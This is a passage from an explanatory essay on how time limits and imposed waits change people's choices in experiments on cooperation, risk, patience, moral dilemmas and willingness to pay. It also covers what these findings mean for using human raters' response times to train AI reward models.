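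Comparing the majority choice of a hurried group with that of an unhurried group is riskier. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer A, with a drift of 0.2, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −1. If everyone has a threshold of 5, A gets 53% of the clicks. If hurrying lowers everyone's threshold to 2, A gets 42%, so the majority switches to B even though no rater's preference has changed. This happens because hurrying increases clicks against one's own preference more among raters with weak preferences than among those with strong ones.

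Ruth's tally might also start nearer to one threshold, perhaps because she tends to click the response on the right. If B is on the right and her tally starts at −0.5, then with a drift of 0.5 she clicks A 79% of the time at a threshold of 2 but only 46% at a threshold of 1. Here a time limit does reverse her usual choice, but the reason is a position bias that she normally overcomes by reading. Shuffling which response appears on the right guards against this.

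Response times within one condition can also help distinguish a reversal from noise. In the basic drift-diffusion model, Ruth's clicks on B take as long on average as her clicks on A. If she mostly clicks A when she is fast and B when she is slow, a reversal is more likely than noise. But Ruth chose when to click, so something else, such as her mood that day, may have affected both her speed and her choice. Experiments that set her response time avoid this problem.

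### Why slow answers are often close calls

Ruth may label slowly because her threshold is higher, which also makes her more consistent, or because her preference is weaker, which makes her less consistent. In the table, she is slowest when she has no preference and is in effect choosing at random, so a slow label is not necessarily a considered one.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain why even the same person's slow choices may be worse than her quick ones. The basic model suits someone who knows how far apart the two options are but not which is better. The paper considers someone who is also unsure how far apart the options are and who finds each moment of thought equally burdensome. If her tally is still near zero after a long time, she can infer that the options are probably about equally good. More thought would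 then help little, so she lowers her threshold as time passes and settles for weaker evidence. With a drift of 0.5, Ruth chooses A 88% of the time when she clicks while her threshold is still 2, and 73% of the time when she clicks after it has fallen to 1.

Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a person's quick choices are more likely to be correct if her prior beliefs are correct. This condition matters for raters. If Ruth wrongly expects most pairs to be easy, she may trust her first impression of a response that opens well and then gets a date wrong. When the conclusion holds, people should choose their usual option faster than the other one. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of the work, reports that this pattern fits data from a 2010 experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel.

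Chess players show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. According to *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), they moved faster under time pressure and more slowly when the position was difficult or the best move was uncertain, and their better decisions tended to take less time.

The evidence on raters is weaker but points the same way. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, three raters judged each pair. Raters who disagreed read more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. However, returning to a passage at least once was more common among raters who agreed. They most often returned to the response they went on to choose, perhaps as a final check. Extra time might therefore mean checking or indecision, and total time does not distinguish the two. The study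 also measured agreement between raters, not whether each rater would stand by her answer.

Short times are ambiguous too. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) cautions that response time may not be a reliable measure of difficulty on its own. Ruth could click quickly because the choice is obvious, or because the pair looks so hard that she gives up. A developer who keeps only the slow labels may therefore discard many clear preferences along with some careless clicks.

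### Training reward models on response times

If slow answers usually indicate close calls, fast ones should indicate strong preferences, and a developer could use response times to estimate how strong each preference is. This would help most where choices are nearly unanimous. With a threshold of 1, A gets 99.8% of the clicks at a drift of 3 and 99.97% at a drift of 4, so distinguishing the two from choices alone would take thousands of labels. The average response times are 0.33 and 0.25, so the second is about a quarter shorter. Software can easily record these times.

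*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a general method for estimating preferences from both choices and response times. It applies the method to an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, where including response times affected the estimates of economically relevant parameters.

Sawarni and colleagues apply the idea to reward models. If the threshold is 1, the gap between two responses equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average time. But a developer usually has one label per pair and has to estimate the average time, and any error in that estimate distorts the gap. They therefore train in two stages. They first fit a rough reward model and a model of response times. They then fit the final reward model with a loss that compares each recorded time with the predicted one and uses the difference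 to correct the label:

loss = (Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Y is the choice, T is the recorded time, t is the predicted time, r₀ is the rough estimate of the gap, and r is the gap being learned. With this correction, small errors in t and r₀ barely affect r.

The gains in their experiments were large. In one set of tests, each with 2,000 comparisons and a threshold not given to the method, adding response times to the choices cut the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 when the threshold was 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was 2.5. But a drift-diffusion process generated all the choices and times. Even the test on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, used an existing scoring model in place of people. The method also assumes that all raters share one reward function. The results therefore show that the method works if raters behave like the model, but that is the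 most doubtful assumption.

Echenique and colleagues drop the assumption that raters want the same thing. In the earlier example, 60% of the group slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. At a threshold of 5, a Bradley–Terry model would rank A first because A gets 53% of the clicks. But the average drift is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28, which favours B. Echenique and colleagues show how to recover this average even if each anonymous rater contributes only one label. They multiply each click by a weight that depends on its response time, chosen so that the mean of the weighted clicks equals the average drift.

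The weights depend heavily on speed. With a threshold of 1, where an undecided rater takes one unit of time on average, the paper's formula gives a click a weight of 9 after 0.1 units, 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after one unit. The method estimates the threshold mainly from how rare very fast answers are. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which the paper acknowledges may be false in practice. This affects whose preferences count, because a rater who is merely less cautious than the others would look like one who cares more.

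Their real data came from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and tested how well each method could recover that average from a pooled, anonymous sample. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, their method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Choices alone left little room for improvement, and choosing between two sums of money involves almost no reading.

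*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weakest assumptions and reports the most relevant test. It assumes only that a given rater answers faster when her preference is stronger, at least among texts of similar length. The method ranks such comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two texts' scores when the answer was faster. With simulated times, it matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data.

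They then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot responses while software recorded how long they took. They scored the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Training on choices alone scored 52.6. Adding the real response times lowered the score to 47.2, about the same as the 47.7 from random rankings. Adding agreement among the four raters who judged each pair, instead of response times, raised it to 55.6. So the method could use information about strength of preference, but the response times in this dataset seem to have contained very little of it.

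### When reading time or distraction dominates

MultiPref's raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge several qualities and give reasons, and the recorded time covered all of this. That time depended much more on the length of the text than on how clear the choice was. For a typical rater, its correlation with length was 0.47, while its correlation with agreement among raters was only −0.08. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared only texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05, partly because raters agreed slightly less on longer texts.

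Reading time can distort the estimate from a method that assumes all recorded time was spent deciding. Suppose the drift and threshold are both 1. Dividing the average choice by the average deciding time correctly gives 1. If the recorded time also includes 3 units of reading, the result is 0.20. If the responses are twice as long and take 6 units to read, it is 0.11, so Ruth's preference would seem to be little more than half as strong simply because the responses were longer.

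A developer could try to subtract the reading time. Sawarni and colleagues treat it as known and show that small errors in it do little harm to their method. They note that researchers often treat this time as constant when people judge images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) cites research in which a document's length predicted reading time especially well. But a prediction based on length assumes that raters read to the end, and many do not.

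Distraction causes a different error. If Ruth answers the phone halfway through a pair, her strong preference looks like a close call. Capping very long times limits this error, and so does using only the order of the times, as Kaufmann and colleagues do. Neither helps with a rater who clicks at random after two seconds, because both methods still treat a fast click as a sign of a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in MultiPref when they ranked fast and slow raters together. Echenique and colleagues' method would make the problem worse, because it gives the fastest clicks the most weight.

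Changing how long raters have to choose also changes what their response times mean. If the submit button stays grey for ten seconds, a preference that was clear to a rater after three seconds and one that took her nine may both be recorded at ten. With a time limit, every choice that would have taken longer ends at or before the deadline. A developer who wants to use response times to measure how strong a preference is would have to collect them on a screen with no enforced wait or time limit.

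## Experiments that force a quick answer

The models of choice differ on whether a time limit can reverse Ruth's answers or only make them less consistent. Economists and psychologists have looked for reversals by giving people a few seconds to make choices that have no correct answer, such as whether to share money, take a gamble, wait for a larger payment or sacrifice one life to save several. Many of these experiments compared people under a time limit with people who were made to wait before answering, so a difference between the two groups could have come from either the hurry or the wait.

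### Cooperation

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people often cooperate by habit, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and become more selfish when they stop to think. They had students play an anonymous game in groups of four. Each student had $4 and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. A student got back only one cent for every two she put in, so she earned most by keeping everything, whatever the others did. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Those who decided within the ten seconds gave 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

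However, this comparison left out about half of Rand's participants, who had missed the deadline. With everyone included, the difference fell to 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 19.0).

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017) repeated the experiment with 3,596 students at 21 laboratories in 12 countries, and Rand advised them on the procedure. Two thirds of the hurried students missed the deadline. Among all students, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less than the group that waited, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more. Among only those who followed their time rule, the hurried group gave 10.4 points more.

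Leaving people out can create such a gap even when the time rules don't affect what anyone gives. Suppose each group has 90 students, of whom 30 decide quickly and give 70% of their money, and 60 decide slowly and give 55%. Each group would average 60% if everyone were counted. In the hurried group, the 60 slow students miss the deadline and the experimenter drops them, which leaves an average of 70%. In the other group, everyone waits the required ten seconds, so the average stays at 60%. The experimenter therefore finds a gap of ten percentage points.

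The Danish laboratory experiment had a similar result. Its hurried group gave 53.5% and its waiting group 61.0%. Excluding the students who broke their group's time rule changed these figures to 73.3% and 60.0%, which reversed the apparent effect. The 65 hurried students who missed the deadline gave about 41% on average.

Counting people who missed the time limit generally understates its effect on people who obeyed it, and a defender of Rand's hypothesis could raise this objection. But most of the late students had hurried too. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and the waiting group between 22 and 34. If the limit made the punctual third of students ten points more generous, it must have made the late two thirds about five points less generous for the overall difference to be close to zero, and nothing in Rand's hypothesis predicts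 that decrease.

Another objection is that a ten-second limit puts little pressure on people who have already read the rules at their own pace. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* applied the time limit to the instruction screen itself, and cooperation fell. Some players may not have had time to understand the game, so it's hard to say whether their first impulse was selfish.

Other evidence is mixed. *Is intuition really cooperative?* found more cooperation under time pressure, using a test designed to get more people to meet the deadline. It also noted that none of the 12 time-pressure or delay studies by unaffiliated groups in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis had found that effect. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found no significant effect. According to Bouwmeester and colleagues, Rand's meta-analysis put the effect of time pressure at 4.3 points among people who met the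 time rules, but only 1.3 points when it counted everyone.

### Who misses a deadline

Dropping late answers would distort the results less if the people who gave them were otherwise like everyone else. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues tested this in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2018). They had 379 students in Munich each make 24 choices between gambles under a tight time limit and 24 without one. The limit applied to each block of 12 choices, so students had to budget their time, and anyone who left a choice unanswered risked receiving its worst outcome.

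Ninety students ran out of time in at least one block. Without the tight limit, these students had spent 324 seconds on their 24 choices, compared with 221 for the others. They had also chosen better, measured by the average payout of the gambles they picked, which was a loss of €1.06 per choice, compared with €1.21 for the others. They chose the gamble with a conspicuous gain 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others.

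If Kocher and colleagues had dropped these 90 students from the hurried condition only, the remaining students would have seemed more drawn to conspicuous gains under time pressure, even if the limit had changed nobody's choices. On the early choices that everyone reached in time, each group's average payout was almost the same with or without the tight limit. The slow students did worse later, when they had little time left. A rating project that discards timed-out pairs could lose labels from its most careful raters in the same way.

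### Risk

In two experiments, with 176 and 95 participants, Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann (2013) gave some people four seconds to choose between gambles and others no time limit. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports that hurried people took fewer risks when all the outcomes were losses, and about as many when all were gains. When gambles mixed gains and losses, hurried people gave more weight to whichever of the two stood out. They preferred a mixed gamble to one with only losses, and one with only gains to a mixed gamble, although in each case the gamble they rejected had the better average outcome.

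Kirchler and colleagues ran four larger experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. A typical question offered a choice between a sure €4 and a coin flip for €10 or nothing, and others offered the same choice with losses. One group had seven seconds to answer, and another had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering. Very few people failed to answer in time, so selection is a minor concern. The hurried group gambled less often than the waiting group when the question involved gains (61% of choices, compared with 67%) and more often when it involved losses (53%, compared with 46%). Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann had found the opposite for losses.

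The last of the four experiments helps explain the disagreement, because it also had a group with no time constraint. Each group had 202 students.

| | Seven-second limit | No constraint | 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled for gains | 59.5% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Gambled on losses | 45.3% | 45.4% | 39.5% |
| Estimated noise, gains | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated noise, losses | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

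When choices involved losses, the hurried students gambled as often as those with no time constraint, and only the students who had to wait behaved differently. So the difference that Kirchler and colleagues found between hurried and waiting students probably came from the wait. When choices involved gains, both the time limit and the wait seemed to make students gamble less, which neither a theory of hasty instincts nor a theory of careful reasoning would predict.

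The last two rows of the table show choice noise, which Kirchler and colleagues estimated separately from people's attitude to risk. Their model resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, except that it divides the difference in dollar value between the options by the noise. Based on the estimates for gains, a student would pick an option worth one dollar more to her 75% of the time under the time limit, 81% with no constraint and 83% after the wait.

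Noise also shows up directly in contradictory answers. Someone who chooses a certain €3 over the coin flip, but then the coin flip over a certain €4, has contradicted herself. Depending on the experiment, 17% to 29% of the hurried participants switched back and forth between the options as the certain amount rose, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait.

After allowing for noise, Kirchler and colleagues still found that attitudes to risk differed between the hurried and waiting groups. Their pooled estimates imply that a coin flip for $10 or nothing was worth $4.58 to the hurried group and $4.72 to the waiting group. A coin flip to lose $10 or nothing was as bad as a certain loss of $4.06 for the hurried group and $4.42 for the waiting group. Both differences are modest. The difference for losses probably reflects the wait, since the estimated attitude to losses in the last experiment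 was the same with the time limit as with no constraint.

Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, compared tight time limits with a generous one and made no one wait, so an enforced delay can't explain their results. In their first experiment, 43 people chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with two seconds for each pair and once with 30. They picked the riskier gamble 40% of the time when hurried and 36% when not. In the second experiment, the tight limits for 60 people were based on each person's speed during practice and averaged about four seconds. They picked the riskier gamble 38% of the time when hurried and 34% when not.

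Random clicking could explain why the share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40% when people were hurried, even if hurrying didn't make them bolder. Clicking at random would produce 50% risky choices, so if people did that on three in ten of their hurried choices and chose as usual on the rest, the share would rise to 40%.

Olschewski and Rieskamp therefore fitted a model with one number for a person's attitude to risk and another for noise in their choices. Hurrying raised noise in both experiments, and they found no systematic change in attitude to risk. The choices support this. Hurried people chose the riskier gamble less often when it was very attractive and more often when it was very unattractive, whereas greater boldness would have led them to choose it more often in both cases.

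The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. If the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3% of the time when unhurried and 10% when hurried. If it was the safer one, the figures were 17% and 22%.

The experiments are small, so some change in attitude to risk could have gone undetected. In the first, the 95% interval for the change extends to almost half of participants' average aversion to risk, though in the second it extends to only about a fifth. Hurrying may also do more than add noise to people's choices. In the first experiment, the estimated share of people who used a simple rule, such as comparing only the worst outcomes, rose from 4% to 23%. The second experiment also suggested an increase, but less clearly.

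### Patience

Extra noise pulls a person's choices towards an even split, so a time limit that pushes them further from an even split must have some other effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*. In their first study, 126 students in China chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, for example 40 in seven days or 60 in 30 days. Each student made 200 choices at their own speed, 50 with a two-second limit and 50 after a ten-second wait.

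Students chose the later, larger payment 65.5% of the time with the time limit, 58.9% at their own speed and 53.9% after the wait. On average, hurrying made them more patient. The mental simulation model of Imas and colleagues would suggest the opposite, because in that model people with less time to imagine the future give it less weight.

Students who were patient at their own speed became even more patient when hurried, and impatient students became even less patient, a split that the averages don't show. Random clicking would instead have moved both groups towards 50%.

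Chen and colleagues think the explanation is that, with only two seconds to answer, students were influenced more by whichever they considered first, the amounts or the delays. Students answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to an option. The researchers measured when the cursor's direction began to depend on the difference between the amounts, and when it began to depend on the difference between the delays. The amounts came first for 99 students and the delays for 26. Under the time limit, students who considered the amounts first chose the larger payment more often, and those who considered the delays first chose it less often.

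This measure may not isolate timing. A student who cares a lot about money will steer strongly towards the larger amount, so the researchers will detect the amount's influence earlier even if she read the amount and the delay at the same time. To test whether timing itself matters, Chen and colleagues ran four more studies with 227 other students, showing them either the amounts or the delays first.

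In one experiment, students saw either the payment amounts or the delays 1.5 seconds early, or saw both together, and could not answer until both were visible. They chose the later payment 57.0% of the time when the amounts came first, 52.8% when everything appeared together and 48.1% when the delays came first. Showing one piece of information slightly earlier was therefore enough to change some choices, even with no deadline.

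The effect of the deadline could also come from students leaning towards one option before they read anything, which would matter more when time is short. In the first study, a model with separate starting times for amounts and delays did not predict new choices significantly better than a standard drift-diffusion model, which can include such a lean. On Ruth's screen, shuffling the responses would even out a lean towards one side, but not the head start that B gets from its numbered list.

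### Moral judgement

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene, one of Rand's co-authors, has a different theory about moral dilemmas. He thinks a quick emotional reaction makes people reluctant to harm anyone, and slower reasoning leads some of them to accept harming one person to save more. If so, hurried people should be less willing to sacrifice one life for several, especially when they would have to kill with their own hands. Earlier experiments had mostly supported this prediction, but some were small.

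Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested whether time pressure changes moral judgments in 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants judged whether a sacrifice was acceptable in four dilemmas, answering either within 35 seconds or after waiting at least 35 seconds. Across all four, hurried people approved of the sacrifice 48.6% of the time and people who waited approved 45.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants appear to be largely the same people as in the first three of Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how people respond to deadlines.

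The results for single dilemmas don't fit Greene's theory well. Hurried participants were more likely than those who waited to approve of pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people (25%, compared with 15%). They were also more likely to approve of diverting a trolley onto a track with one worker on it (66%, compared with 59%), but less likely to approve of throwing an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat (46%, compared with 51%).

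Random clicking alone can't explain this pattern. If three in ten hurried people had clicked at random, approval of the push would have risen from 15% to about 25%, which matches the observed rise. But approval of diverting the trolley would have fallen from 59% to about 56%, and it actually rose to 66%.

The time limit may have affected reading as much as moral reasoning. The English version of the footbridge dilemma is about 120 words long, so many participants would have had little time left after reading it once. Some may have skimmed the details that make pushing a stranger seem much worse than pulling a switch. The 35-second wait may mainly have given people enough time to read.

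The same participants also chose four times between keeping a sum of money and giving it to a charity. Some had to decide within seven seconds, and others had to wait seven seconds before deciding. Hurried people gave the money away 44.1% of the time and those who waited did so 46.3% of the time, which again is not a clear difference. This is further evidence against the idea that thinking makes people less generous.

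Time pressure can have more than one effect at once. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), people could punish others after a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. Time pressure made them less likely to punish for moral reasons but more likely to punish regardless of how the game had gone, so a simple count of punishments would have mixed the two effects.

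### Answering fast and then slowly

Comparing separate groups doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 45% of a hurried group and 45% of an unhurried group approve of a sacrifice, thinking may have changed nobody's answer, or it may have moved 20% of people from approval to disapproval and another 20% the other way.

In a two-response design, each person answers the same question twice, first as quickly as possible and then with unlimited time. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) used this design for moral dilemmas in *The Intuitive Greater Good*. For the first answer, they gave people a deadline and made them hold a pattern in memory at the same time, so that they could do little reasoning.

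Greene's theory implies that many people who end up approving of the sacrifice first reject it. Bago and De Neys found that most of them had approved from the start. They concluded that people can have quick intuitions on both sides of a dilemma, and that the stronger one usually determines their answer without much reasoning.

However, the second answer is not independent of the first. People may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or use the extra time to think of reasons for it, so the design could underestimate how much deliberation would change a fresh judgement. The design could also overestimate this effect, because some people switch through choice noise alone. A group who answered quickly both times would show how many people do so.

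### Which shifts hold up

The best-supported effect of a tight time limit is that choices become noisier. Kirchler and colleagues and Olschewski and Rieskamp both found this using different gambles, limits and models, and the errors people made on clearly worse gambles show it without any model. Noise may be most of the effect of time pressure on risky choices. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a meta-analysis, reported that the direction of the effect depended on culture and on whether choices involved gains or losses. It found that time pressure made people in countries like the United States less willing to gamble on losses. But in Kirchler and colleagues' American sample, hurried people gambled on losses more often than people who waited. Wegier and Spaniol (2021), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, found that hurrying reduced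 gambling on losses when people read a description of the odds, in agreement with Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann. These studies disagree about the direction of any general shift in people's attitude to risk.

Rand's finding that time pressure increases cooperation has held up less well, because the effect mostly disappears when the analysis includes people who missed the deadline. The effects on moral judgments are less likely to be noise, but they vary between dilemmas and may depend on how much of the text people had time to read.

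The change in patience is the strongest candidate for a real shift, because the two-second limit moved individual students away from an even split, in a direction that their mouse movements helped predict. Chen and colleagues replicated the effect of showing one piece of information first, but they tested the time limit in only one study, at one university. The limit made some students more patient and others less, so a designer who looked only at the average would misjudge its effect on many of them.

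## Experiments that impose a wait before choosing

In the time-pressure experiments, the waits lasted from 7 to 35 seconds and mostly served as a contrast to a deadline. Other researchers have dropped the deadline and made people wait an hour, a night or a week between seeing a choice and making it. Without a deadline, a difference between the groups comes from the wait itself or from something that happened during it. The second possibility needs checking, because people can rest, talk to relatives or look things up while they wait.

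### An hour's wait before dividing up work

Imas and colleagues, who argue that extra time helps people imagine the future, published three experiments in 2022 that made people wait before choosing. In the first, 122 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, took on about three hours of work for $20. They counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, which took roughly a minute per table. Each worker decided how to split the tables between two one-hour work periods, one early and one late.

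Workers who postponed the work usually had to do more of it. In one choice, a worker could do 40 tables early, 60 late, or a mixture. In three others, doing all the work late meant 50, 45 or 40 tables. Each worker made all four choices, and a random draw decided which one counted. Each work period lasted an hour even if it contained few tables, with any leftover time free, so doing the tables early did not end the session sooner.

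Workers who had to wait an hour between seeing the options and choosing put an average of 35.4 tables in the early period, compared with 30.4 for workers who chose immediately. Those who waited put all the work in the early period in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for the others. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to nine extra tables.

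The later answer is arguably the better one here, because workers earned the same pay and spent the same three hours whether they did 40 tables or 60. But a worker who wants her free time first is not making a mistake, and Imas and colleagues did not ask workers which answer they would stand by.

### The delay control and the commitment group

An hour's wait gives people time to think about the options, but it also moves the work to a later hour, gives them a rest and gets them used to waiting. Imas and colleagues added two groups to separate these effects.

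| Group | Sees the options | Chooses | Works in | Tables done early | Everything early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice | At the start | At the start | Hours 1 and 2 | 30.4 | 46% |
| Wait | At the start | After an hour | Hours 2 and 3 | 35.4 | 73% |
| Delay control | After an hour | After an hour | Hours 2 and 3 | 29.1 | 45% |
| Commitment | At the start | At the start | Hours 2 and 3 | 31.6 | 48% |

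Workers in the delay-control group knew that they would have to divide up some work, but they did not see the options until the hour had passed. They waited as long as the others and worked in the same two hours, but they could not spend the wait weighing 40 tables against 60. Their choices were similar to those of people who had not waited, so rest, the time of day and getting used to waiting can't explain the effect.

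Imas and colleagues used the commitment group to test another explanation, that people who waited had planned ahead. People often mind work more when it is about to start than when it is an hour away, which economists call present bias. Someone who saw the options an hour ahead might have resolved to work early while that was still easy to do, and then kept to the plan. The commitment group made a binding choice at the start about how to divide the work between the second and third hours. If planning ahead explained the effect, this group should have done at least as many tables early as the group that waited, but it did significantly fewer. Using a model that allowed for both influences, Imas and colleagues estimated that present bias reduced the weight people gave to later work by about 9% and that choosing without a wait reduced it by another 16%.

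A designer who disables Ruth's submit button for ten seconds could also use the delay control, in which a second group of raters waits ten seconds on a blank page before the pair appears. If both groups changed their answers by the same amount, the change would not be due to thinking about the two responses.

### A laboratory repeat and a grocery shop

Because the online workers could have asked friends for advice during their hour's wait, Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where participants could read or watch videos but could not talk to each other or use their phones. Those who waited put an average of 33.8 tables in the early period, compared with 29.6 for those who chose at once. They chose to do everything early 56% of the time, compared with 30% for those who chose at once.

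Right after dividing up the work, the participants answered seven short puzzles they had not known about. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though the answer that first comes to mind is ten. Psychologists use such puzzles, called the Cognitive Reflection Test, to measure whether people check their first thought. If waiting had made people more careful in general, those who waited should have solved more of them. They averaged 2.00 correct answers on the three original puzzles, compared with 1.97 for those who had not waited, and 2.50 on the four newer ones, compared with 2.53.

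Imas and colleagues conclude that people used the wait to think about the particular choice they faced. With 72 participants, the test could have missed a small general gain, and some people may have seen the puzzles before. But the delay control supports this conclusion, since an hour's wait without the options had no effect. If this holds for raters, making Ruth wait over the tenant's question would not make her more careful with the next pair.

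The third experiment took place at a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Imas and colleagues gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. The coupon was worth one bag at first and gained a bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Some customers could redeem it on the spot. For the others, the whole schedule started a day later. In the first group, 25% took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9% in the second.

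This comparison is more confounded than the other two. Customers who could redeem the coupon on the spot were already in the shop, while the others had to come back either way. Customers who took the flour at once also didn't have to trust the shop to honour the coupon later. Imas and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but the difference remained when they controlled for how far customers lived from the shop and how much they trusted other people.

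Fewer customers took the smallest amount of flour when they had to wait before choosing, but the wait does not seem to have increased the average amount. Among customers who let the first opportunity pass, those with the imposed wait redeemed their coupons 0.73 days sooner. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, because anyone who can resist a bag of flour on the spot is probably patient already. However, selection does not affect the average over everyone in a group. If all the customers without the imposed wait who resisted had held out for the full four days, that group's average delay, counting those who redeemed at once, would be 3.00 days, and the average for the group with the wait would be 2.98. If they held out for less than four days, the difference in favor of the group without the wait would be larger.

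### A night to think before naming a price

Economists use contingent valuation surveys to estimate what people would pay for something that no market sells, such as clean water from a planned network or the survival of a rare bird. An interviewer describes the good and asks people what they would pay for it. Most have never considered the question and have to answer within minutes, but some researchers have given them a night to think first.

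Dale Whittington and colleagues tested an overnight wait in Nigeria in 1992, as Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011) recount in *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”*. They described planned water taps to everyone, then asked half the respondents immediately what they would pay and the other half the next day. Those who waited offered about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private ones. Later surveys on sanitation gave mixed results. In Ghana, extra time lowered offers only for sewer connections, and only among households that already had piped water.

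A survey in the Philippines also found that people offered less when they had time to think. Among people who answered at once, those who heard a higher opening price offered more, but the opening price made no difference among those who had time to think. The opening price has no bearing on what a toilet is worth to a family, so this is some evidence that the later answers depended less on an irrelevant feature of the question.

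The largest body of evidence concerns vaccines against cholera and typhoid. Between 2002 and 2006, Cook and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 people in Hue in Vietnam, Kolkata in India, Beira in Mozambique and Matlab in Bangladesh. Groups given a night to think were willing to pay on average 41% less for their own vaccination, or 36% less without an extreme estimate from Hue, and 28% less to vaccinate the whole household. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance. In Kolkata and Matlab, where people said yes or no to a single price, the share who said yes differed significantly at only two of the prices. But models that combined the prices and allowed for differences between respondents showed a fall in all four places.

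In Kolkata, people who had the night to think were also more certain of their answers about a cholera vaccine, with 86% very certain, compared with 68% of those who answered at once. There was no difference for the typhoid vaccine.

Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, tested how time to think affects people's uncertainty about what they would pay. Students at the London School of Economics said how sure they were that they would pay each of 11 amounts, from £2 to £400 a year, to protect African elephants. One group of 37 answered at once, and another 37 first had seven to ten days to think. The average amount, weighted by how sure students were, was £17.64 for the first group and £12.83 for the second. But the average amount that students were definitely sure of paying hardly differed, at £7.25 and £6.46. The wait mostly removed amounts that students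 had thought they might pay. The range between what a typical student would definitely pay and what she would definitely refuse shrank by about half, from £5–£200 to £4–£103.

A third group of 37 students first agreed or disagreed with seven statements, such as that the poachers should pay, and then gave their amounts immediately. Their average was £17.36. Prompting people to consider their reasons on the spot did not have the same effect as waiting a week, which suggests that a checklist may not be able to replace a wait. But the groups were small, and a better checklist might do more.

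### Contradictions in the Hue survey

Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, checked whether people in Hue contradicted themselves, because lower offers and greater certainty don't show that people were clearer about what they wanted. Each of the 400 people filled in six cards. Each card offered a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine or neither, and gave each vaccine's price, how well it worked and how long it lasted. Some vaccines appeared on more than one card, so a person could contradict themselves by choosing a vaccine over nothing on one card and nothing over the same vaccine on another. Their answers could also favour the more expensive of two otherwise identical vaccines.

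Of the 200 people who answered during the interview, 22 contradicted themselves at least once, compared with 14 of the 200 who kept the cards overnight. The difference could be chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). About half of all respondents followed a pattern that could not reveal a contradiction, such as always choosing the cholera vaccine. Excluding these respondents, the rates were 22% and 13% (p = 0.05).

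The people who had answered at once then kept their cards overnight too, and could change their answers. Of the 22 who had contradicted themselves, 18 still did, and the remaining gap between the groups was well within what chance could produce. This comparison has the advantage of following the same people, but only four of them fixed all their contradictions.

People can also become more consistent without becoming clearer about what they prefer. Those who took the cards home could lay all six side by side and make their answers match. Cook and colleagues mention that someone might have picked the single best vaccine from the whole set and refused the rest. Of those who had the night to decide, 56 refused every vaccine, compared with 37 of those who answered at once. Someone who always refuses gives consistent answers whatever she thinks of vaccines. Ruth could likewise make her labels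 more consistent by checking them against each other at the end of the day, but this would not show that she would give the same labels a month later.

### Familiar and unfamiliar goods

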